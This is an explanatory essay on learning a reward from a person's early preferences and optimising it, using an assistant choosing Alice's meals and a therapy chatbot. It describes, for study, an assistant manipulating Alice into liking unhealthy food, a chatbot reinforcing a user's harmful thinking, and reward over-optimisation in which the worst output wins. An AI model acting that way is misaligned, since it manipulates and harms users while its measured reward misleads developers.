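# Learning a Fixed Reward from a Person's Initial Preferences and Optimising Under It

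## What the method does and what it assumes

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. In one family of methods, developers collect evidence about a person's preferences, fit a rule that estimates how the person would score behaviour, and train the system to score well. If they collect the evidence only at the start and never update the rule, the person's initial preferences govern everything the system does later, even after the person changes their mind.

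*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the difficulty with Alice, a woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. The assistant can keep refusing, which follows the wishes she had when she was worried about her health, or place the order, which respects her autonomy now.

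An assistant that uses only Alice's initial preferences will keep refusing. Some readers will think this is exactly what she asked for, and others will think an adult should be free to order a hamburger. Describing exactly what such an assistant does requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores.

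### Rewards, policies and horizons

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the system, called an agent, observes its situation and acts, and the situation changes. A reward function gives each step a number, with higher numbers being better. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives each possible action a probability based on the situation. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward. An assistant with a horizon of one step considers only tonight's dinner, while one with a horizon of a year can accept displeasing a customer tonight so that the customer is healthier in the spring.

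The usual mathematical model for all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores that step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so whatever still matters about the past has to be part of the description of the present. The agent's task is to find the policy π with the greatest expected total reward:

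max over π of E_π [ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summing from t = 0 to t = H − 1

E_π is the average over all the random outcomes possible when the agent follows π. R has no time index, so the same rule scores every step. This is harmless in chess, because the meaning of checkmate doesn't change during a game.

### Learning a reward, then optimising it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that tasks such as ordering food, answering emails and running a business lack the clear winner or score that chess and Atari games have. Users often recognise a good result without being able to write down what makes it good, and the measures that engineers write down instead tend to fail when a system optimises them. Leike and colleagues cite the BLEU score for machine translation and the Inception score for generated images, which are poor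 proxies for quality and lead to degenerate output when optimised directly. Similarly, if a programmer wrote a rule that subtracts a point for every calorie Alice eats, an assistant would earn a perfect score by getting her to eat nothing.

Leike and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to learn the reward function. Their plan separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. Developers estimate a reward function, called a reward model, from the user's feedback, often from her choices between pairs of behaviours. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to collect as much reward from that model as it can. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. If the second assumption holds, a user can train an agent to do things she could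 not do herself.

Separating reward learning from optimisation also has practical advantages. The user does not have to comment on every action, which matters when an agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game. Engineers can use a more capable agent with the same set-up, and they can assess whether the objective is right separately from how well the agent pursues it.

Freezing the reward model simplifies Leike and colleagues' scheme, in which the system learns the reward and optimises it at the same time, with the user still giving feedback. They warn that agents learn to exploit reward models that stay frozen. Carroll and colleagues therefore present the strictly sequential version as one possible interpretation of reward modelling. In this version, the system learns the reward at time 0, then optimises that same function over the whole horizon. For example, the developers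 of a therapy chatbot could fit a personal reward model to a new user, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations, with the fitted model scoring every turn.

Present-day language models are trained in a similar way. In the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, developers first train the policy on demonstrations, then train a reward model on judgements between pairs of answers, and finally optimise the policy against that model. The reward changes only if developers collect preferences repeatedly, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, or let the policy and evaluator evolve together. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but still relies on preferences collected at a particular time. According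 to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), it trains a policy whose implied reward best explains the observed preferences.

Leike and colleagues consider a single agent and a single user. They deliberately leave out of scope whose preferences the agent should serve and how to trade off the preferences of different users. But the question of whose preferences to serve arises even when Alice is the only user, because she disagrees with herself.

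### The static-preference assumption

A reward function without a time index describes a person correctly only if their preferences do not change over time. Carroll and colleagues call this the static-preference assumption. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls it the "stationarity assumption" and notes that alignment methods may make it by treating a particular set of values or preferences as a static target.

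Few people defend the assumption of fixed preferences as a description of human psychology. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that human preferences drift constantly with experience. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change among the difficulties that proponents of preference-based alignment acknowledge. Practice has been slower to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that applied methods often rely on static snapshots, which may capture only what people said in a single session. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes current fine-tuning methods as treating preferences as if they were homogeneous and static.

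In one of its two senses, the assumption is a factual claim that the person's preferences do not change, and evidence can settle much of the dispute over it. The claim is more plausible than it sounds, because a fixed reward function can produce changing requests. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another, but a single reward function that takes fullness into account covers the hours before and after the meal. If Alice's doctor told her that the original diagnosis was a mistake, her orders might change while her wish to be healthy stayed the same. Carroll and colleagues grant that satiation and changed beliefs should perhaps not count as changes in the reward function. They reply that reward-learning methods do not reliably separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, so what the methods learn from a person today will differ from what they would learn in ten years,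 whether or not the person's deepest values change.

The assumption can also be a claim about authority, that a person's early preferences should keep governing the system even though preferences change. Evidence that people change can't refute this claim, but anyone who makes it has to explain why the earlier evaluation outranks the later one. Alice's case offers a possible reason, because she foresaw her change of heart and gave an instruction about it. A person who spent an afternoon choosing between pairs of chatbot answers gave no such instruction. The frozen reward function looks the same in both cases and is optimised the same way, so nobody can tell from the finished system which claim its developers were relying on, and they may not have considered the question.

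*Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning to a snapshot of a person's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. That is often a fair worry, but the date of a preference is a poor guide to how deeply the person holds it. In Alice's case, the snapshot may well contain the long-term commitment, and her later request may be a lapse from it.

### A model in which the scorer can change

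To reason about such cases Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP so that the person's evaluations can change and the AI system can affect the change. They call the result a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP, and it has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of external states, such as what is in Alice's fridge and what she has eaten this week.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states. A single cognitive state θ covers everything in the person that affects how she evaluates outcomes: preferences, beliefs, moods. θ₀ is her state at the start and θₜ her state at step t.
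- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next external state together with the next cognitive state.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

Two of these parts differ from those of an ordinary MDP. The transition function takes the system's action as an input and includes θₜ₊₁ in its output, so what the assistant does tonight can change how Alice judges things tomorrow. There is also a separate reward function for each cognitive state, so R_θ and R_θ′ may give different scores to the same hamburger on the same evening. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which Θ has only one member.

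Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would output if applied to a person in state θ to learn how she would then evaluate any possible step. They make no claim about an underlying "true" reward function. They doubt that one exists, and doubt even more that anyone could access it.

### Two objectives that differ in one subscript

With a family of reward functions available, "maximise total reward" is an incomplete instruction until somebody says which member of the family does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of completing it, and two of them are needed to understand the method. The initial-reward objective is

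max over π of E_π [ Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summing from t = 0 to t = H − 1

In words: choose the policy with the highest expected total when the person as she was at the start scores every step, however much she has changed by the time the step occurs. The real-time-reward objective is

max over π of E_π [ Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summing from t = 0 to t = H − 1

In words: choose the policy with the highest expected total when the person scores each step as she is at that step.

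A person's later preferences can be far from their initial ones. In an invented example spanning four evenings, Alice starts by giving a healthy dinner 2 points and fast food −3. By the third evening her cognitive state has shifted, and she gives a healthy dinner −2 and fast food 3.

| What the assistant does | Total under the initial-reward objective | Total under the real-time-reward objective |
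|---|---|---|
| Healthy dinners on all four evenings | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Healthy dinners twice, then fast food twice | 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2 | 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10 |

The two objectives rank the two policies in opposite orders. Suppose the assistant could bring the shift forward by an evening, with no loss of reward, by talking Alice out of her worries. Under the real-time-reward objective, one healthy dinner followed by three fast-food dinners would total 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 11, which is more than 10, so the objective favours talking her out of them. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant that is trained to maximise her future satisfaction and learns that soothing her health concerns works better than endlessly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up sincerely content with her unhealthy meals, which she might have found horrifying on the first day.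 Under the initial-reward objective, bringing the shift forward gains nothing in this example, because four healthy dinners total 8 whatever state she is in.

Both objectives add scores across time, and philosophers dispute whether a person's well-being can be added up this way. The real-time objective also assumes that the earlier and later Alice use the same units when it adds, for example, 3 points from the later Alice to 2 points from the earlier one. Nothing in the learning procedure guarantees this. If the earlier Alice knew that her later self could outweigh her, she might report −300 for fast food instead of −3. The later Alice could exaggerate in return, and Carroll and colleagues point out that such a contest has no natural stopping point. The initial-reward objective avoids this problem because every number in its sum comes from the initial Alice, although this relies on stipulating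 that only her scores count.

### Why adding the cognitive state does not settle who scores

A reader who knows MDPs may object that this new formalism is unnecessary, because the state is supposed to contain everything relevant. One could define an enlarged state (s, θ) and use a single reward function that depends on it. Alice's changing tastes would then be part of the state, like the contents of her fridge.

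The enlarged state lets the agent track how Alice changes, but it doesn't determine the reward for each step. The reward now has the form R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), and on the evening when Alice's state shifts, θₜ and θₜ₊₁ differ. Evaluating the step using θₜ, her state at the beginning of it, is the most natural choice, but it adopts the real-time-reward objective without justifying the preference for θₜ over θₜ₊₁ or θ₀. If the objector replies that the enlarged model doesn't commit anyone to θₜ, then the model leaves the choice open, just as the DR-MDP does.

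Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any rule U that assigns a total value to a complete history of states, cognitive states and actions, one can build an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The MDP's state records the whole history so far, and its reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the value U assigns to the complete history. A fixed reward function over a rich enough state can therefore reproduce the initial-reward objective, the real-time-reward objective, or any other objective of this kind. However, the construction takes U as an input, so it does not determine which U to use.

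Merging everything into one function also makes some questions harder to ask. If Alice is happily manipulated one evening, the family R_θ lets us compare the score she would have given that evening before any manipulation with the score she gives it at the time. A single function of the current state assigns the evening only one score, so it cannot represent a disagreement between the two.

The choice of scorer makes no difference when one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" when no such policy exists. Alice's problem is ambiguous because, with the numbers above, her earlier self would want healthy dinners every night and her later self would want fast food every night.

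Studying the numbers more closely probably won't resolve the ambiguity either. A second woman might ask her assistant to refuse her certain foods while she has an eating disorder, then ask for a hamburger months later, when she is recovering. Her states, actions, transitions and scores could match Alice's exactly, yet many people who would side with the earlier Alice would side with this woman's later self. Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with two toy problems that are mathematically identical but prompt opposite intuitions. If both intuitions are right, any general rule that uses only the formal structure to choose which self's scores to use will treat one of the two women wrongly.

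## Learning the reward from early preferences

The initial-reward objective scores everything with R_θ₀, which developers can't observe directly and must estimate from what Alice says and does. They collect evidence of her preferences, assume a model of how those preferences produce the evidence, and search for the reward function that makes the evidence most likely. Most of the problems come from the assumed model.

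### From choices to numbers

The evidence can be comparisons (which of these two dinners would you rather have?), demonstrations (a week of meals Alice ordered for herself) or ratings (four stars out of five). *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) treats many kinds of evidence as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to pick what serves her better. The set contains two items in a comparison, and everything she could have done instead in a demonstration. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so its designers can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward.

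For language models the usual evidence is comparisons, and the usual model of them is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If options A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. To fit the rewards, developers minimise the loss

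L = −Σ ln P(chosen over rejected), summing over all the comparisons

A comparison adds little to this sum if the model assigned a high probability to the option the person chose, and a lot if it assigned a low one.

Suppose Alice compares a healthy dinner (A) with fast food (B) ten times and picks the healthy dinner eight times. Write p for P(A over B). The loss is −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the difference in reward gives

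r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

In a real system, a neural network computes the reward from a prompt and a response. Developers fit the network to thousands of comparisons at once, using the same loss.

Ten answers are weak evidence. A fair coin lands heads at least eight times in ten about 5.5% of the time, so Alice could have given these answers without having any preference. If she had picked the healthy dinner all ten times, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, so no finite difference would fit best. Engineers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large values.

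Even unlimited answers from Alice would not fully determine her reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit Alice's choices exactly as well as 101.39 and 100, and adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the fit. This doesn't matter if the system answers one prompt and stops, but it does over a long horizon, because tonight's answer affects which situation Alice is in tomorrow, and comparisons made within each situation don't reveal which situation she would prefer. To find that out, developers would have to ask her to compare whole weeks.

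A reward difference of 1.39 means that Alice picks A 80% of the time, so it measures how consistently she chooses and only indirectly how much she cares. If she cares deeply about her health but is distracted by television when she answers, the fitted difference will be small, while a trivial preference that she always follows will get a large one. This is one reason that rewards learned from an earlier and a later Alice may not be on the same scale.

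Comparisons are also hard to predict. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note that the person weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety and tone together, while the model receives only the final choice. They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between assistant replies. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Giving the models four features of the replies, such as length and whether the reply was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84.

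### Early and late answers in one pool

Suppose the developers ask Alice the same ten questions a year later, and this time she picks fast food eight times. If they add the new answers to the old ones, the dataset contains ten choices of each dinner, and the fitted difference is ln(10/10) = 0. The fitted reward function now represents Alice as indifferent between the dinners, although she had a clear preference both times. The model gives her a 50% chance of choosing the healthy dinner on either occasion, when the actual rates were 80% the first time and 20% the second.

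The developers can't detect the mistake from the pooled totals, because a person who was indifferent all along would have produced the same totals. The result also depends on how many questions they happened to ask. If they had collected thirty later answers instead of ten, with Alice choosing the healthy dinner at the same rate, it would have won 14 times out of 40 and the fitted difference would have been about −0.62, even though neither the early nor the later Alice had changed.

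Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect between people in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. If one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one, a shared reward model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. The remedy is to include the user's identity in the model's input. For Alice, the equivalent is to include the date of each answer. This gives a reward difference of 1.39 for her early answers and −1.39 for her late ones, and somebody then has to choose which to optimise.

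Freezing the early reward settles that choice in advance and avoids the averaging. This is an advantage over careless pooling if the early answers describe the early Alice well.

### What one session records

Alice's answers reflect her beliefs and mood on the day as well as her lasting preferences, so the fitted reward does too. If she answers just after a large lunch, she may undervalue dinner. If she wrongly believes that a salad dressing is good for her heart, the fitted reward will favour that dressing. In Carroll and colleagues' therapy-chatbot example, the user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers fit his reward model. The model scores those patterns highly from then on, even if he was about to start questioning them.

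The way developers ask about preferences can also change the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, collect examples from psychology. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of participants' social security numbers) changed how much participants would pay for goods. In another, the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

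A reward function that accounts for hunger can separate its effect from Alice's tastes only if the data include answers she gave when hungry and when full. In their critique, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each pair of responses as a treatment and the person's choice as its outcome, and ask when past choices support a prediction about a pair the person never saw. One of their conditions, positivity, requires every relevant combination of factors to have some chance of appearing in the data. When two factors always occur together, no analysis can tell their effects apart. A single session after lunch contains no answers from when Alice was hungry. A dataset collected entirely in January contains none from July, so if the date affects what Alice prefers, the early data can't show how.

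Another of their conditions is that nothing unrecorded influences both the questions and the answers. Developers break this condition when they let users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a population of medical experts and laypeople. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. A model fitted to their choices may rate answers to niche questions higher for containing jargon, so a frightened layperson who asks one may get jargon too. Something similar could happen with a single person. During a month of worry about her health, Alice would ask mostly about symptoms and prefer cautious replies. The fitted model could then favour caution in every later conversation about symptoms, even when she is merely curious.

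These conditions are demanding, but all statistical learning relies on versions of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers deliberately vary the prompts and responses and record the relevant facts about each user. For a reward that developers intend to freeze, those facts would include the date and circumstances of each answer.

### Separating reward from irrationality

So far the developers have assumed that Alice usually picks what she prefers. Researchers have examined that assumption most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. A reward function often describes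 behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in every situation, and it can guide a system in situations nobody has demonstrated.

A person's behaviour doesn't fully determine her reward, even when she chooses well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Roughly, adding a bonus when she enters a situation and subtracting it when she leaves doesn't change her best course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve ambiguities of this sort. They identify another ambiguity that no amount of watching can resolve, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

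They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is a "planner", which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose that Alice orders a salad every night for a year. At least three pairs fit:

- She wants to be healthy and chooses well.
- She wants to be unhealthy and unfailingly picks the option that serves her aims worst.
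- She wants nothing in particular and orders salad by reflex.

All three predict every order exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more data cannot help.

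Preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out the second Alice, even though she seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds very little to the program, so the perverse Alice is about as simple as the sensible one. The Alice with reflexes and no goals is among the simplest. An explanation that people would endorse has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for this last step is qualitative, and they state it as a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what counts as reasonable.

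Yet people work out what their friends want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, which they did not get from observation alone. The Bradley–Terry model includes the normative assumption that better options are chosen more often, which rules out the perverse Alice. I think their theorem shows that part of every learned reward comes from the designer, not that learning a reward is hopeless.

 

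If the designer is wrong about how a person makes decisions, the fitting procedure doesn't reveal the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward, which need not be the one she has. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adds that the inference can be very sensitive to such errors. Early answers are also risky because a new user may still be learning what the options are like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods assume a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time, even when they allow for human error.

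What a method can learn from a person's choices depends on the model of choice it assumes. Milli studies an economic theory in which a person first chooses a menu and later chooses from it, under temptation. A method that treats the later choices as rational cannot recover what she wanted before the temptation, however many choices it observes. Choices between menus can reveal it. For example, Alice might prefer an app that lists only healthy restaurants to one that lists every restaurant. Someone who never felt tempted would have no reason to prefer the shorter list. For n items, Milli gives a procedure that recovers the person's preferences over menus from a number of menu comparisons that grows as n² log n, or n log n if an approximation is enough. The procedure requires that the person correctly foresee her own temptation.

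Alice's first instruction, to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, was a choice of a smaller menu. Under this theory, that choice reveals more about what she wanted that day than any number of dinner orders. But the theory assumes that her later order is a lapse. If she has changed her mind, applying the theory will give the wrong preferences, and her orders alone don't show whether she has lapsed or changed her mind.

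### One person's reward from a few answers

Fitting a separate reward model to each user from scratch typically takes thousands of answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce this to between 10 and 20 by assuming that people's preferences are mixtures of a few common ingredients:

r_user(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

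Here x is the prompt and y the response. Each φ is a base reward function that all users share, and might score something like formality or conciseness. Developers learn these functions beforehand from many people's comparisons. Only the weights w differ between users, so a new user's answers only have to determine a few numbers. The method also picks the questions whose answers it can least predict. 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

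Shenfeld and colleagues tried this on 28 volunteers, using base functions learned from language models simulating users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices set the weights, and the last 15 were between a standard GPT-4o response and a personalised version. The personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is encouraging for so few answers, though the test questions came straight after the learning questions.

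Results on larger datasets of real people are weaker. Lee and colleagues represent each user as a probability distribution, which is wide when the user has given few or varied answers. They tested this method on PRISM, a dataset of conversations and preferences from people in many countries. For users not seen in training, it predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, against 60.2% for a single reward model shared by everyone. With one to nine example comparisons per user, it still beat the other personalised methods. On a benchmark where researchers can set how much users differ, the gap was larger at the most diverse setting (95.1% against 90.5%).

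Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, asked how much of a personalised model's accuracy comes from the personal part. They split each user's weights into a component shared by the whole population and an individual deviation, then deleted the deviations. On Community Alignment, another large preference dataset, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They also fitted deviations for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. Adding these deviations was never more accurate than using the population's reward alone, and with five comparisons it was about 1.2 points less accurate. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

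To check whether their method had found no individual differences because it couldn't detect them, Eldagla and colleagues inserted artificial opposing preferences into the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. They caution that real differences could be weaker than the artificial ones, or take a form their method misses. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also reports a diagnostic that showed little sign of individual differences. Giving each user somebody else's fitted parameters barely changed which responses the personalised models selected.

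Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the released code of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, so stray brackets and quotation marks showed which response had been rejected. After they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

These findings suggest that a frozen reward may not hold Alice to her own earlier preferences. If the individual part of her reward model contributes almost nothing, the system is holding her to the average preferences of other people.

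Accuracy on held-out answers from the same dataset doesn't show whether a reward fitted to someone's early answers will still predict her choices months later. Lee and colleagues leave adaptation to evolving preferences for future work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a short repeat test, in a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

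Noisy answers could produce this one-third disagreement even if no one's preferences changed over the three days. If Alice's preferences never change and she picks the healthy dinner with probability 0.8 each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The comparison is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", but a completely stable reward difference of ln 4 would produce the agreement that the study found. To tell a changed preference from a noisy answer, researchers would have to repeat questions within each session as well as between sessions.

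## Optimising later outcomes under the learned reward

A fitted reward function only gives scores. To get behaviour from it, developers must find actions whose scores add up to a high total over the horizon, which they can do by planning or reinforcement learning.

A planner uses the MDP's transition function T, which models what each action leads to. In a small problem, it can work backwards, finding the best action for every situation that could arise at the last step, then at the step before, given what would follow, and so on back to the present. Suppose early Alice scores an evening of batch cooking at −2 because it takes over her kitchen, and the cooking adds 1 point to each of the next six dinners. The best plan is not to cook if the horizon is one evening, but to cook if it is seven, because −2 + 6 = 4. Every score in this sum comes from early Alice, including the one for the dinner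 six evenings later.

Conversations have too many possible continuations to search like this, so chatbot developers usually train a policy by trial and error. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy generates several replies to each prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the average is 2.5, so only the reply that scored 5 becomes more likely.

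Training a policy on whole conversations requires somebody for it to talk to, and real users can be unsuitable, as patients are for a partly trained therapy chatbot. Developers can instead have another language model play the user, or train the policy on a fixed collection of recorded conversations, which is called offline reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) combines the two. The researchers had a language model invent personas for a task such as teaching, write conversations that ended in success or failure, and revise the unrealistic ones. They then used offline reinforcement learning to train an agent on these conversations.

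### The therapy chatbot

Carroll and colleagues use the therapy chatbot to show what happens when developers apply this kind of training to one person's initial preferences. Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought might include the belief that one mistake at work proves he is worthless. If he likes replies that agree with him and dislikes replies that challenge him, the reward model fitted to his answers gives higher scores to replies that agree.

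The chatbot then practises on a simulated Charlie. Suppose it challenges him early on, and by the tenth turn he is grateful. His gratitude does not itself increase the chatbot's reward, because the reward still reflects the initial Charlie's preferences. The challenge increases the total reward only if it leads to later turns that the initial Charlie would have scored highly enough to make up for any reward lost on the challenge.

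When the real Charlie starts using the chatbot, it will probably encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought, which can keep him thinking that way. If he changes his mind anyway, how the chatbot treats him depends partly on the simulator used in training. If the simulated Charlie sometimes changes his mind, the chatbot is trained to give the changed Charlie what the initial one wanted. If the simulated Charlie never does, the chatbot first encounters a changed Charlie after deployment, and its training gives little indication of how it will respond.

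Simulated users may well change too little. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared LoCoMo, a synthetic dataset, with three months of real users' behaviour. It measured the share of a user's topics that appeared on only one of two consecutive days. This share averaged 63% for real users and 17% for synthetic ones. This is only indirect evidence about preferences, because people can move between topics without changing how they evaluate anything. LoCoMo is also only one dataset.

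The outcome also depends on whose judgements the developers use and what they ask about. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model using a reward model fitted to clinical psychologists' judgements of replies, so a patient's liking for agreement would not determine the scores. Even a reward learned from Charlie alone might favour some replies that challenge him if the developers asked why he wanted therapy, since people often go to therapy to change.

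### A year of meals

A longer version of Alice's story shows how much the choice of scorer can matter. Suppose her assistant chooses one dinner a week for 52 weeks. Early Alice gives a healthy dinner +1 and fast food −1. After week 20, her preferences change and the two scores swap, whatever the assistant does.

| What the assistant does | Total under the initial reward | Total under the real-time reward |
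|---|---|---|
| Always healthy | 52 | 20 − 32 = −12 |
| Follow the current self | 20 − 32 = −12 | 52 |

An assistant that optimises the initial reward orders 52 healthy dinners and gets a perfect score. Alice dislikes the last 32 of them.

For any horizon H of at least 20 weeks, always ordering healthy dinners earns H under the initial reward and 20 − (H − 20) = 40 − H under the real-time reward. The gap between them is 2(H − 20), which grows with the horizon.

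| Horizon in weeks | "Always healthy", initial reward | "Always healthy", real-time reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 52 | 52 | −12 | 64 |
| 104 | 104 | −64 | 168 |

A developer who tested the assistant for 20 weeks would find no disagreement. After that, each week adds 2 points to the gap.

Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.95 per week, the 52-week gap shrinks from 64 to about 11.6, and the real-time total for healthy dinners rises from −12 to about 7. Alice still dislikes the later dinners as much, but they count for less in the sum. The initial reward still ranks "always healthy" first.

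Shortening the horizon wouldn't help Alice in this example, because no dinner affects any other. An assistant that considers only the coming week orders the same food as one that plans the whole year, as long as both score every dinner with early Alice's reward function. The orders depend on how long the assistant keeps using that function. An assistant that relearned her reward every week and replanned from her current state would switch to fast food in week 21.

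### Misstated rewards and outdated rewards

So far the assistant has known exactly what early Alice wanted. In practice developers may have misjudged her, and they may also keep using a correct judgement after she has changed. If R̂ is the fitted reward, the difference between its score for a step and the score Alice would give at the time is

R̂ − R_θₜ = (R̂ − R_θ₀) + (R_θ₀ − R_θₜ)

The bracket R̂ − R_θ₀ is the misstatement, which better data can reduce. The bracket R_θ₀ − R_θₜ is the drift, which remains even if developers learn R_θ₀ perfectly. In week 30 of the meal example, the drift for a healthy dinner is 1 − (−1) = 2. Someone who thinks early Alice's preferences should govern the whole year would count a misstatement as an error, but not the drift.

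A small error in the learned reward can do a lot of damage under strong optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The fitted reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third output. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output narrowly scores highest. Training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the products to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If the original model produces the three outputs 60%, 39% and 1% of the time, the new probabilities are as follows:

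| Optimisation | Share of the worst output | Average fitted reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| λ = 0.005 | 48% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| λ = 0.002 | nearly 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces a middling output with the best one, but strong optimisation finds the output that the reward overrates. The fitted reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the outputs were steadily improving. Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimisation.

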